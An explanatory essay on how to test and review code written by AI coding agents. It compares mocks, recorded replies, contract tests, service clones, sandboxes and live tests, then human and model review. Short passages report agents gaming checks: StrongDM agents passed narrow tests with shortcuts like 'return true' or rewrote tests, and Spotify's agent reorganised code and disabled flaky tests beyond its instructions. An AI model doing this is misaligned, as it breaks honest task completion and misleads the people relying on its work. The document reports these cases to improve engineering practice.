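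A project could also have a high share of agent test commits that add mocks because its instructions call for them. The instruction file for Home Assistant, a home-automation project, tells agents to mock external APIs and use realistic data, and 61 of the 87 test commits by agents there added mocks. The instructions for browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, say to "never mock anything in tests" except the language model itself. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, and two of them seemed to break the rule.

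They also report that agents use a narrower range of test doubles. Of the 496 projects where agents had added mocks, 32% had at least one agent commit with a "fake", while 57% had one from other authors. Using fewer fakes would be a drawback, since a fake can keep track of state. But the gap may reflect the number of commits, because the other authors had made about ten times as many mock commits across the whole dataset and so had many more chances to use each kind at least once.

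The number of mocks matters less to a merge decision than whether any test exercises the real connection they replace. *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* is one team's account of a suite in which no test did. Its author, Raph, manages SAM, an open-source platform that runs coding agents on rented machines. AI agents write most of SAM's code, and over eight pull requests the agents rebuilt the part that takes a task from a user, prepares a machine and starts an agent on the task. The user-interface package alone had 828 passing tests, and an automated reviewer had examined every pull request.

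In the first real trial, the platform prepared the machine, marked the task as in progress, and did nothing more. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting at an empty prompt. The platform had called `createAgentSessionOnNode`, which only added an entry to a list. The agent started when somebody opened the page in a browser, but the feature was meant to run unattended. The project's documentation said that the call started the agent and gave it the task.

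Raph says that the tests checked each component in isolation, and does not mention mocks. But a mock of the call based on that documentation would have started the agent, and the tests would still have passed. The fix added one new endpoint and two calls to it, in a change of about 629 lines.

Raph concedes that an ordinary integration test would have caught the fault. But Raph argues that agents make such gaps more likely, because they build what a specification contains without asking about what it leaves out, and because their many component tests inspire confidence. This is plausible, but a single incident can't establish it, and human teams have long shipped unconnected parts too.

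### What mocks are good for

Mocks are still useful despite these problems. The Python Basics tutorial advises both people and agents to avoid them where possible, but makes an exception for payment services and email, where testing the real behaviour is impractical. In those cases, it recommends checking that the code calls the right method at the right time with the correct parameters. For the shop, the test would assert that checkout requests exactly one charge, of 1,500 cents, to the right card. This test still assumes what a proper request looks like, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about how the service handles a charge.

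Sometimes a test needs to check the call itself. Fowler's example is a cache, which gives the same answers whether or not it works, only more slowly if it doesn't. A test can use a spy to count calls to the slow source behind the cache. After two identical requests, the source should have received one call. This test would have caught the useless cache that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro let through.

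Mocks are most valuable for rare errors. A developer can't make a payment company's servers fail halfway through a charge, but can make a mock do it in one line:

```python
payments.charge.side_effect = Timeout
```

After a timeout, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has paid. It shouldn't ship the order yet or send a second charge under a new identifier. This case might take months to appear in real traffic, and a random sample of past orders would probably miss it.

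A test that fails against a mock is often better evidence than one that passes, because it assumes less about the real service. A pass shows that checkout handles declined cards only if the mock declines a card exactly as the service would. But if checkout charges the customer twice after a mocked timeout, the code has a fault as long as such a timeout can happen, even rarely.

A mock has to report an error in the same form as the real library. If a payment company's library reports a timeout by returning status 504, but the mock raises a `Timeout` error, the agent may write careful recovery code that never runs with the real library. A developer can check this by reading the library's source code, or by cutting off the network once and seeing how the library reports the failure.

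## Test doubles and checks closer to the real service

The shop's mock answers a declined card with status 402 because the agent guessed that the payment service would. To get higher fidelity, meaning responses that match the real ones more closely, a developer can replace the guess with saved replies from the service, the company's published description of its API, the service's source code, a clone, or the service itself. These options catch different mistakes, and some depend on material or help that an outside customer can't get.

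### Recorded replies

A recording tool sits between the code and the real service and saves each request with its reply. In later tests, it answers from the saved replies. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) lists HoverFly, WireMock and Mountebank as widely used examples. Replay is as repeatable as a mock and takes less than a millisecond.

Suppose the developer records one payment with a card that the bank declines. The saved reply has status 200 and `"authorised": false`, so checkout wrongly marks the order as paid and the test correctly fails. The recording preserves the service's field names and types, so it avoids the misspelled field name and the string `"false"`.

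This works only if someone thinks to record a decline. When a request has no match, some tools return an error or an empty reply, and others return the closest recording, which for a declined card could well be an approval. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records and replays AI agents' runs, is stricter and by default ends the replay with an error at any departure from the recording. Under that rule, the shop's test would fail and reveal the missing recording instead of passing wrongly.

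Recording also needs a service the developer can reach. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 83% of tests with mocks use them because the real dependency is unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up. It concludes that recording is ruled out in most realistic cases. That seems too pessimistic for an outside API, since a service too unreliable for daily tests may still work long enough for one recording. But if the payment company renames a field next month, replay will keep using the old name until someone records again.

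More elaborate tools are designed to answer requests that nobody recorded. The method in Du (2016), *Opaque Response Generation*, uses an algorithm from genome sequencing to find the most similar recorded request, then copies details of the new request into the old reply. Du reports an average accuracy of over 99%, but in Zhang's comparison the same approach gave the right values in 7% of scenarios. The results differ largely because Du tested on a held-back part of the recorded traffic, which resembled the rest, while Zhang concentrated on errors and edge cases that the recordings lacked. Du's conditions are closer to those of a shop testing ordinary purchases, which its mock already handled correctly.

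### Stubs generated from a specification

Many services publish a machine-readable description of their API, usually in the OpenAPI format, which lists the operations, fields, types and status codes. All 17 practitioners interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (Lercher, Glock and colleagues, 2023) documented their web APIs this way. Tools such as Prism turn the description into a working stub with almost no effort.

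A stub like this exposes a misspelled `authorised`, because its replies use the service's spelling, but it won't expose the unpaid order. As Zhang points out, such a stub for a payment service returns status 200 for every well-formed charge, whatever the card or amount. The description lists `authorised` as true or false, but not which cards produce which value.

API descriptions also omit rules that the format could express. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues found that the OpenAPI file for Azure Blob, Microsoft's file-storage service, gives a type or other limit for only 63 of 107 parameters. Permission requirements often appear only in the accompanying prose, which a stub generator doesn't enforce, so the stub accepts requests that the real service would refuse.

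### Contract tests

A contract test checks a real service against the requests and responses its callers rely on. Pact, a common tool for this, is "consumer-driven", meaning that the calling team writes the contract. For example, suppose the payment service belongs to another team in the shop's own company.

1. The shop's developer describes an exchange. Given a card that the bank will decline, when checkout sends a charge of 1,500 cents, the service replies with status 402 and `"authorised": false`.
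2. Pact starts a stand-in server that gives this reply. Checkout runs against it, the shop's test passes, and Pact saves the exchange in a contract file.
3. The payment team takes the file, starts a copy of its service and sets up a card that will fail. Pact sends the request from the file to that copy.
4. The service replies with status 200. The contract says 402, so the check fails and the two teams learn that they disagree.

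The first two steps amount to an ordinary mocked test, and they pass even with the wrong reply. So if the payment team never runs the contract, it is no more useful than a mock.

If the payment team runs its callers' contracts before each release, it can also catch a renamed field before the shop does. One of Lercher's interviewees said, "You will see immediately when you introduce something that breaks it." Lercher and colleagues note that without such a check or a warning from the other team, a breaking change shows up only at the first real call.

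An outside payment company is unlikely to run a small customer's contract on its own servers. The shop can instead send the contract's requests to the company's test system, which would still expose the 402, but the shop would learn of a change only after the company had made it. A contract also covers only the exchanges that someone wrote down, so if none of them is a 20-cent charge, checking it won't reveal the service's 50-cent minimum.

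### Many generated replies

The methods described so far give one reply to each request. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) generates many replies from the API's description and runs the same test repeatedly with different ones. It splits a reply into its smallest parts and uses a language model to generate varied values for each part. It then combines these values into replies until it has used every value at least once. In a separate step, the model generates possible failures, such as timeouts and refused logins. Each test input runs three times, once each at a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of failure per call.

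Their example is a service that rents out beach equipment. It refuses a booking if the forecast has a storm warning or dangerous winds, and just before completing a booking it asserts that the forecast contains only sun or cloud. One generated forecast combined sunshine, light wind and high surf, which passed the first check but failed the assertion. A handwritten mock would more likely have returned a plain sunny day.

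On ten Java services, MockMaster's generated replies exposed 119 distinct server errors, compared with 60 when the services ran with their own mocks or live dependencies. Line coverage improved on only three of the ten, so most of the gain came from running already-covered code with new replies. Of the 119 errors, 54 appeared even when every reply was successful. Generating the replies took between 2 and 54 minutes and cost less than $0.20 per service.

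Some combinations make no sense, such as a day with a low of 82 degrees and a high of 70, and the errors they cause may never happen in live use. Asif and colleagues inspected the errors by hand and found at least one genuine defect behind each of the 119. They also argue that code should survive any reply the description allows, because a later version of the service might send it. That is reasonable for crashes, although a team with limited time may prefer to fix the errors that today's service can cause.

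A bigger limitation for the shop is that the study counted only server errors. MockMaster would probably generate a reply with status 200 and `"authorised": false`, since the description allows it. Checkout would then mark the order as paid without crashing. To catch this, the test needs an assertion that should hold for every possible reply, such as that an order is marked as paid only if the service authorised the charge. This assertion comes from the developer's request and doesn't depend on guessing how the service reports a decline.

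### A language model in place of the service

Zhang's own system, MIRAGE, replaces the service with a language model. The model reads whichever the team can supply of the service's source code, the calling code and a summary of recorded traffic, then answers each request as it arrives. Recent exchanges stay in its input, so an item the test adds to a basket is still there two calls later.

The evaluation covers 110 scenarios, each a short series of calls, across 14 pairs of a program and a service it calls. The pairs come from two public demo shops, Google's Online Boutique and Weaveworks' Sock Shop, and from a system that Zhang wrote and had not published, so that no model could have memorised it. Each scenario ran once against the real service and again against the stand-in.

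Zhang scored the replies in two ways. A structural match required the stand-in to return the same series of status codes as the real service, with the same fields, types and nesting. A value match also required acceptable values wherever the caller reads them, such as the right error message or `authorised` flag. Timestamps and generated identifiers could differ. Fixed rules settled most of the value judgements, and two language models settled the rest, with a person breaking ties.

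| Stand-in | Structure matches | Values match too |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 11% | 0% |
| Rules mined from recorded traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Du's method, given recorded successful replies | 37% | 7% |
| MIRAGE without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| MIRAGE with the service's source code | 99% | 93% |

One scenario resembles the checkout example. Sock Shop's payment service declines charges above $100. For a charge of $100.01, the real service returns `"authorised": false`, but replay and the mined rules both return an approval because no decline had been recorded. Given the source code, the model finds the limit and declines the charge. A checkout function that ignored the flag would pass its tests with replay and fail them with MIRAGE.

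A shop that uses an outside payment company would be in the 18% row, not the 93% one, because such a company seldom shows customers its source code. In that row, the model got every scenario right for Online Boutique's basket, whose behaviour it could infer from the calling code, but for the three payment services its values matched in 50%, 38% and 0% of scenarios.

Two stronger models together fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that failed without the source code. Zhang got a larger improvement by adding one example reply for each operation, with the changeable values removed. Structural matches rose from 33% to 77%, and value matches from 18% to 40%. For the shop, a few recorded replies would probably improve a simulated service more than a better model would, although a 40% rate of value matches is still too low to trust a passing test.

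The comparison also understates what replay can do. The recordings for the two public shops held no response bodies, so replay had to return placeholders. Du's method had bodies only from successful requests, while Zhang had designed the scenarios to emphasise errors and edge cases. The result shows that replay can't reproduce a response that nobody recorded, but not how it performs when a developer has deliberately recorded a decline. One such recording would be enough for the $100.01 charge. Zhang acknowledges that fuller recordings might narrow the gap.

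MIRAGE takes 1.5 to 3 seconds per request and costs $0.16 to $0.82 per service for the full set of scenarios, or about $2 for all 14 services with the cheaper model. It is affordable for a nightly run but slow for tests that an agent repeats after every edit. Eight tests of a whole ordering process gave the same pass-or-fail results with MIRAGE as with the real services. That is a small sample, because even if one test in ten came out differently, all eight would still agree 43% of the time.

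A team that has a service's source code for MIRAGE to read can often run the service itself, though this requires more memory, a database and some configuration. Testing against the running service gives evidence about how the services actually work together. In *RESTberus*, Toniutti, Baldo and colleagues (2026) ran six automatic testing tools on two systems with all the connected services running. On average, 11.7% of the distinct failures arose in a service further down the chain, where a test that mocked the connected services could not have found them. This count covers only server errors, so it leaves out wrong answers like the unpaid order.

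### Clones of whole services

A clone imitates all or a large part of a service and keeps its own data between calls. In Fowler's terms, it is an ambitious fake. Clones used to be too expensive for most companies to consider, but coding agents have changed that.

StrongDM, a company whose software manages access to other services, had agents build clones of Okta (which handles company logins), the task tracker Jira, the chat service Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the clones let the company run thousands of test scenarios an hour without hitting rate limits, triggering abuse detection or paying for API calls. They also let it test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to produce on the live services. StrongDM relies heavily on these tests because its rules forbid human review of the code.

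In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) says that, as he understood it, the agents made each clone by taking a service's full public API documentation and writing an imitation as a single self-contained program. They also aimed for complete compatibility with the popular client libraries, the ready-made code that customers use to call the service. Those libraries are a useful independent check because other people wrote them and customers already use them with the real service. If a library can't read a clone's reply, the clone is probably wrong.

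StrongDM does not say what the clones alone cost. It advises spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, a figure that covers its whole way of working. Willison finds the approach much less interesting at that price.

#### Checking a clone against the original

The basic check is to send the same requests to the clone and the live service and compare the results. StrongDM says it does this "until we stop finding behavioral differences", but doesn't report how many differences it found or how it searched for them. The search method matters because a team that compares only ordinary requests will stop finding differences early.

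Older clones can still differ from the real services in many operations. Azurite is Microsoft's imitation of its Azure storage services, and LocalStack, from another company, imitates services from Amazon. Mazhar and colleagues sent the same automatically generated calls to the imitations and the real services, and compared the replies and the stored data. Of 255 API operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently in at least one case. The imitations' developers had certified 37 of those 94 as fully supported, and 22 of LocalStack's had passed all five of its certification methods.

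Some differences between Azurite and the real service don't appear in the reply. When asked to restore a deleted storage container, both gave the same answer, but the real service brought the container back with its contents and Azurite created an empty one. Other differences are in timing. In one project, a test deletes a container and recreates it under the same name. Azurite deletes the container immediately, so the test always passes. The real service deletes it in the background and rejects the new container until it finishes.

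Mazhar and colleagues then ran the test suites of ten open-source projects against both the imitation and the real service. In five projects, some tests gave different results. There were 100 such tests in all, and 96 of these were false passes, meaning they passed on the imitation but failed on the real service. Most of them (79) belonged to a single project, so the total is a poor guide to a typical project, but it is still worrying that nearly all the differences were false passes.

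People built those clones over many years. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro write one directly from Amazon's documentation. It matched the real service on 3 of 12 series of calls. In one mismatch, the clone reported success instead of an error when asked to start a machine that was already running. The clone matched on 11 of 12 when the model had to describe each resource as a set of states and permitted changes, which a fixed program then executed. Twelve is a tiny sample, and current agents are far more capable. But even a more capable agent can't learn behavior from documentation that omits it, so Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a further stage that compares the clone with the live service.

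#### When the same kind of agent writes the clone and the code

Suppose the payment company's documentation says that a declined charge "returns a payment error", without giving the status code. An agent assumes the code is 402 and builds a clone of the service that sends 402. Another copy of the same model makes the same assumption and writes checkout code that handles 402. Every decline scenario passes against the clone, but if the real service sends a different code, the checkout code misses the decline and the live shop ships unpaid orders.

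Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent, as StrongDM does, doesn't solve this. The scenarios still run against the clone, so they can't catch a mistake about the service that the clone and the code share. A shared misreading would be less likely if a different model or people built the clone, except where the documentation itself is wrong.

More effort from the agent may not help if it goes into making tests pass. Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from tests in 165 tasks and asked six models and three coding agents to recreate them. In Java, the agents' mocks ran without errors more often than those of models working without an agent's tools, but they were not consistently more faithful to the originals. Extra time made somewhat more of the agents' mocks run but did not make them more faithful. A mock's replies were among the hardest parts to reconstruct. The study compared the recreated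 mocks with mocks written by people, not with live services, so it measures fidelity only indirectly.

A clone is only a large mock unless someone compares it with the live service. The comparison has to include declines, repeated requests and values at the limits, and someone has to redo it when the service changes.

### The vendor's sandbox

Many payment companies offer a sandbox, a separate version of their service in which no real money moves. Customers get test keys and test card numbers, usually including some that are always declined. One checkout with such a card exposes the shop's fault, because the sandbox sends the decline with status 200, as the live service does. This test doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the documentation, because the payment company decides how the sandbox replies.

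A sandbox can still differ from the live service. It may have looser rate limits, faster replies or no fraud checks. A new test account also won't hold the 101 orders needed to expose the paging fault. Azurite shows that a vendor's own imitation can be wrong, although a sandbox may share much more code with the live service than Azurite does.

Sandbox tests also need a network connection and fail when the sandbox is down. Two agents using the same test account at once can interfere with each other's data. An unattended agent also needs a key, but a sandbox-only key can't charge a customer. These drawbacks matter less if the developer records the sandbox's replies, including the decline, and replays them in the everyday tests.

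### A small test against the live service

Some faults appear only with the real keys, account settings and network. For the shop, a live test could buy the cheapest product with the company's own card, check that the order is paid and refund the charge. It would find a missing permission or an expired key within seconds. If it ran every day, it would also catch a renamed field, quite possibly before a customer ran into the problem.

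Live tests are poorly suited to an agent's edit-and-test loop. *Open Problems in Fuzzing RESTful APIs* (2022) describes CatWatch, a program that fetches project data from GitHub. During automatic testing, the call to GitHub seemed to hang, so the code that reads the reply never ran. The paper still recommends testing against live services, but not for regression tests, because live data keeps changing. Asif and colleagues later found that CatWatch's tests took 60 minutes and were unstable with live GitHub, but took 4 minutes and were stable with generated replies.

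Testing against a real service can cost very little. Mazhar and colleagues ran 189 tests from Orleans, a Microsoft project, against real Azure storage. Each run made over 120,000 calls, and 500 runs cost $74.50, or about 15 cents each. To save more, they built a tool that runs most tests against an imitation of the storage service and switches to the real one for any test that calls an operation where the two are known to differ. Payments are harder to test live because a test can't safely cause thousands of declines, and the payment company might mistake the attempt for fraud.

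### Which faults each method can reveal

The table applies these methods to five faults from the shop, given a test that sends the relevant request and checks what the shop does with the reply.

| Method | Misspelled field | Decline sent with status 200 | 50-cent minimum charge | Orders after the first 100 ignored | Field renamed next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | Yes | If recorded | If recorded | If recorded | After a new recording |
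| Stub from a specification | If the specification is right | Rarely | If the specification lists it | Rarely | After an updated specification |
| Contract test that the provider runs | Yes | If in the contract | If in the contract | If in the contract | Yes, before release |
| Many generated replies | If the specification is right | Usually | Only as a generic error | Sometimes | After an updated specification |
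| Language model with the source code | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | With the new source code |
| Language model without the source code | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Clone | Usually | If the clone copies it | If the clone copies it | If the clone copies it | After a new comparison |
| Vendor's sandbox | Yes | With a test card that declines | If the sandbox enforces it | With enough test orders | Once the sandbox changes |
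| Small live test | Yes | With a card that declines | With a small enough charge | On a busy day | At the next run |

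## What human review adds once the tests pass

Even if the shop's tests run properly, take their expected answers from the request and use replies recorded from the payment company, a developer could have good reasons to reject the change. Merging it commits the shop to maintaining the code, keeping it secure and living with its design. A careful reader may also notice faults the tests missed.

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

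In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, directly compared test results with human review. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests and 31 had failed, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

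The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had previously merged. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the maintainers' judgement and divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches, even allowing for the noise.

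The adjustment makes a large difference but depends on only 47 patches, so the 68% could be off by about 13 points in either direction. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches were finished versions that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems.

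The maintainers also could not run the projects' tests or style checks on such old versions of the code, though METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which removed one possible reason to refuse a patch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current agents.

The maintainers could refuse a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or being of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch refused for either of the first two reasons is a false pass, like those that the SWE-bench audits exposed. Better tests of behaviour could have caught those faults but would not have caught poor quality.

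Some patches passed the tests but didn't properly work, while maintainers rejected others for code quality, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without properly working. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, maintainers objected only to the quality of Opus 4's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

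Maintainers' fussiness over the last details does not seem to explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

### A benchmark built from maintainers' standards

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has turned such standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one, and such a change scores zero. Any other change is scored by the weighted share of criteria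 it meets, including non-blocking ones such as readability.

Automated graders apply the criteria, so maintainers don't read the agents' patches. Hidden tests check the behaviour. On the more open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts these tests to the agent's names and wording, so a correct solution doesn't fail because a function has a different name. The graders also check that the agent's own tests fail on the unpatched code, but a test with a wrong expected answer can still pass this check.

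The graders judge scope by checking which files the agent changed and how many lines it added, and sometimes by asking a model whether an edit stayed within one function. A model also compares the code with written quality standards. Before Lu and colleagues accept a task, its author imitates a lazy programmer and tries to get a wrong solution past the criteria. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, to check that the criteria accept it.

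One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others straight to the error output:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Users see the right text, so a test of the program's output passes. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go to it. The task's author made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and tidied it up afterwards. A low score on this benchmark can therefore reflect one project's strictness as well as an agent's mistakes.

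When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on all 150. Fable 5 soon beat it on the hardest tasks with 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a later version of the benchmark gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online. On the 100 hardest tasks of that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026).

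Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than the previous version, with larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Some of these blockers test thoroughness. For example, if a request reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points | Score on version 2.0 |
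|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |

A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker and up to 100% if it clears them all, so these scores are not merge rates. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker, and up to 54.5% failed at least one. Unlike METR's categories, the score does not separate failures of function from failures of style.

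Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells coding agents and trains models for them, but its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth in the newest scores among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't inspect the criteria, because Cognition said at the launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks. The standard may also be higher than the projects' own, since the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0.

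The October comparison came too early to include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees. The tasks were not specifically about code, so the results are only weak evidence of how a maintainer would judge the two models' code.

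### Code that works and is insecure

Suppose the developer asks for a page where customers can view their receipts, and the agent writes this:

```python
def show_receipt(customer, order_id):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    return render_receipt(order)
```

The test logs in as a customer, opens one of that customer's orders and finds the right total. It passes, and the page works. But any customer who changes the order number in the address bar can read a stranger's name, home address and purchases, because the code never checks whose order it is.

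The tests cover what customers should be able to do, but security also requires blocking unauthorized actions by other people. Mutation testing would not help because this function has no ownership check to break. A reviewer might notice that the function never uses `customer`, but a linter might flag that too.

The PATCHBENCH experiment showed that a patch meant to close a security hole can pass its test and leave the hole open. Ordinary human review does not reliably catch such holes. While Cognition was checking its new tasks, one of its agents found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that models can check for the known classes of vulnerability far more systematically than a developer reading a change. The paper's cited evidence on insecure AI-written code is a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot, which is much too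 old to show how often today's agents make such mistakes. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may overlook the same weakness when reviewing code as when writing it. For the receipts page, the most useful check would be a deliberate attempt, by a person or a program, to open someone else's order.

### The case for merging without human review

StrongDM, the company that built clones of outside services for its tests, has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* how the company tries to make up for the lack of review. Early on, its agents sometimes satisfied narrow tests with shortcuts such as `return true`. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code if both were in the same codebase. The company therefore wrote scenarios that each follow a user through a whole task. It often stores them outside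 the codebase, for the same reason that researchers hold back data from a model in training.

A language model judges how each scenario turns out. StrongDM then calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. It prefers this to a pass or fail result because much of its software contains AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run.

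An average of this kind can hide a serious fault. Suppose the shop has 40 scenarios and runs each one 25 times. If the judge accepts 975 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97.5%. The 25 failures might be scattered across many scenarios, or they might all come from the one in which the bank declines the card, which would mean that the shop never handles a decline correctly. Separate results for each scenario would reveal this. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so the account doesn't show whether the method works as well as review.

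At Spotify, people still review the agent's changes, but a model judges them first. Once a change has passed the build and the tests, this judge compares it with the original instructions and can veto it. Spotify added the judge because its agent sometimes did more than it was asked, for instance by reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. The judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent then corrected itself in about half of those cases. When Spotify described the system, it had not yet measured how often the judge was right.

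Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that an agent at Vercel, a web hosting company, reviews and merges 58% of pull requests by itself in a repository that receives more than 400 a week. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, but faster merging is not evidence that the merged code was good.

Monperrus makes the fullest argument for ending mandatory review. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and a study at Microsoft concluded that reviews there rarely found deep faults in logic. Agents make the problem worse because they produce far more code than people have time to read. A reviewer faced with hundreds of plausible lines approves them because they look right and the tests pass. The team then has a long review queue and very little assurance that the code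 is correct. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review every change and call in a person only when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

The criticism of hurried review is convincing, since a reviewer who approves code because the tests pass adds nothing to the tests. The claim that agents are good enough to take over review is weaker. Its main evidence is their success on SWE-bench, which measures whether patches pass tests, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. An agent that can fix a bug may also be a poor judge of somebody else's fix.

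The proposal is less sweeping than the paper's title, because it still requires human approval for risky changes, new designs and regulated code. A function that charges customers' cards would surely count as risky, so a person would still review the shop's checkout code.

### Wrong instructions and responsibility

Scenarios and judges compare code with a statement of what it should do, and that statement can be wrong. Suppose the developer had asked for refunds within 30 days of the order, when the shop's policy is 30 days from delivery. An agent that followed the instruction would write the wrong function. Tests and scenarios based on the same instruction would pass, and a judge that compared the change with the instruction would approve it.

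A colleague who handles returns would have a good chance of spotting the refund mistake, especially from a plain description such as "a parcel that takes a week to arrive leaves 23 days to return it". The developer who wrote the instruction is less likely to notice it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* proposes that models do the routine checks while people judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. That division is sensible, but reviewers will catch the refund mistake only if they also question the plan.

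The other reply is that someone has to take responsibility for the code. If checkout charges a thousand customers twice, someone at the shop has to stop it, return the money and explain what happened. A manager can be answerable for code without having read it, but whoever repairs it at short notice needs to understand it. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Anthropic expects its engineers to understand every line an agent writes, at least for now, because the code may contain unknown security holes and engineers need to respond quickly to incidents. Monperrus accepts that a named person must be legally accountable for some regulated code.

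Naming a responsible person gives them a reason to look for bugs, but this helps only if they have time to look and the power to reject the code. Jarmak says humans have real control only if they can stop or change an action, and warns that an approval step may just record a click that could not have changed anything. Jarmak's own approval queue failed an audit for this problem.

### Whether another model can review

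Many companies already use models as reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a team of reviewing agents. The agents look for bugs in parallel and try to confirm each one before reporting it. Anthropic leaves the approval of changes to people. More comments presumably mean more faults found, but the percentages don't show how many faults the agents missed.

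In the BOBA experiment, models that judged finished code did little better than guessing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked what a reviewing model needs in order to do better. They had six older or smaller models review the work of stronger coding agents and accept it, reject it or say they were uncertain. The main sample was 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. Hidden tests showed that 101 of the attempts were defective, most often because something was missing.

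One request was that a database lookup in Django should reject any value other than true or false. The agent added this condition, along with a test:

```python
if value not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError
```

In Python, the number 1 counts as equal to `True`, so the code still accepts 1. The condition looks right and is in the right place. A reviewer has to know this quirk or run the code with 1 to see the fault.

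Reviewers did badly when they read only the patch. Given nine patches with missing behaviour, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted all of them. Guo and colleagues then organised the material for the reviewers into the requirements, the changed code and an unchecked list of things that might be missing. The reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more correct work. On a set of 32 attempts, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective ones and 86% of the correct ones, so it caught most defects largely by rejecting nearly everything.

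When the six reviewers also saw the results of the hidden tests, two of them judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly. Those tests had determined which attempts counted as correct, so the reviewers only had to follow the results. Another reviewer still rejected 47% of the correct attempts.

Guo and colleagues also built a reviewing system that didn't need hidden tests. It first rejected attempts that changed no code or caused errors that a static checker could detect. It then had a model write a new test, and kept the test only if the old code failed it. The system accepted attempts that passed this test and rejected those that didn't. When it had no usable test, Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to accept the attempt.

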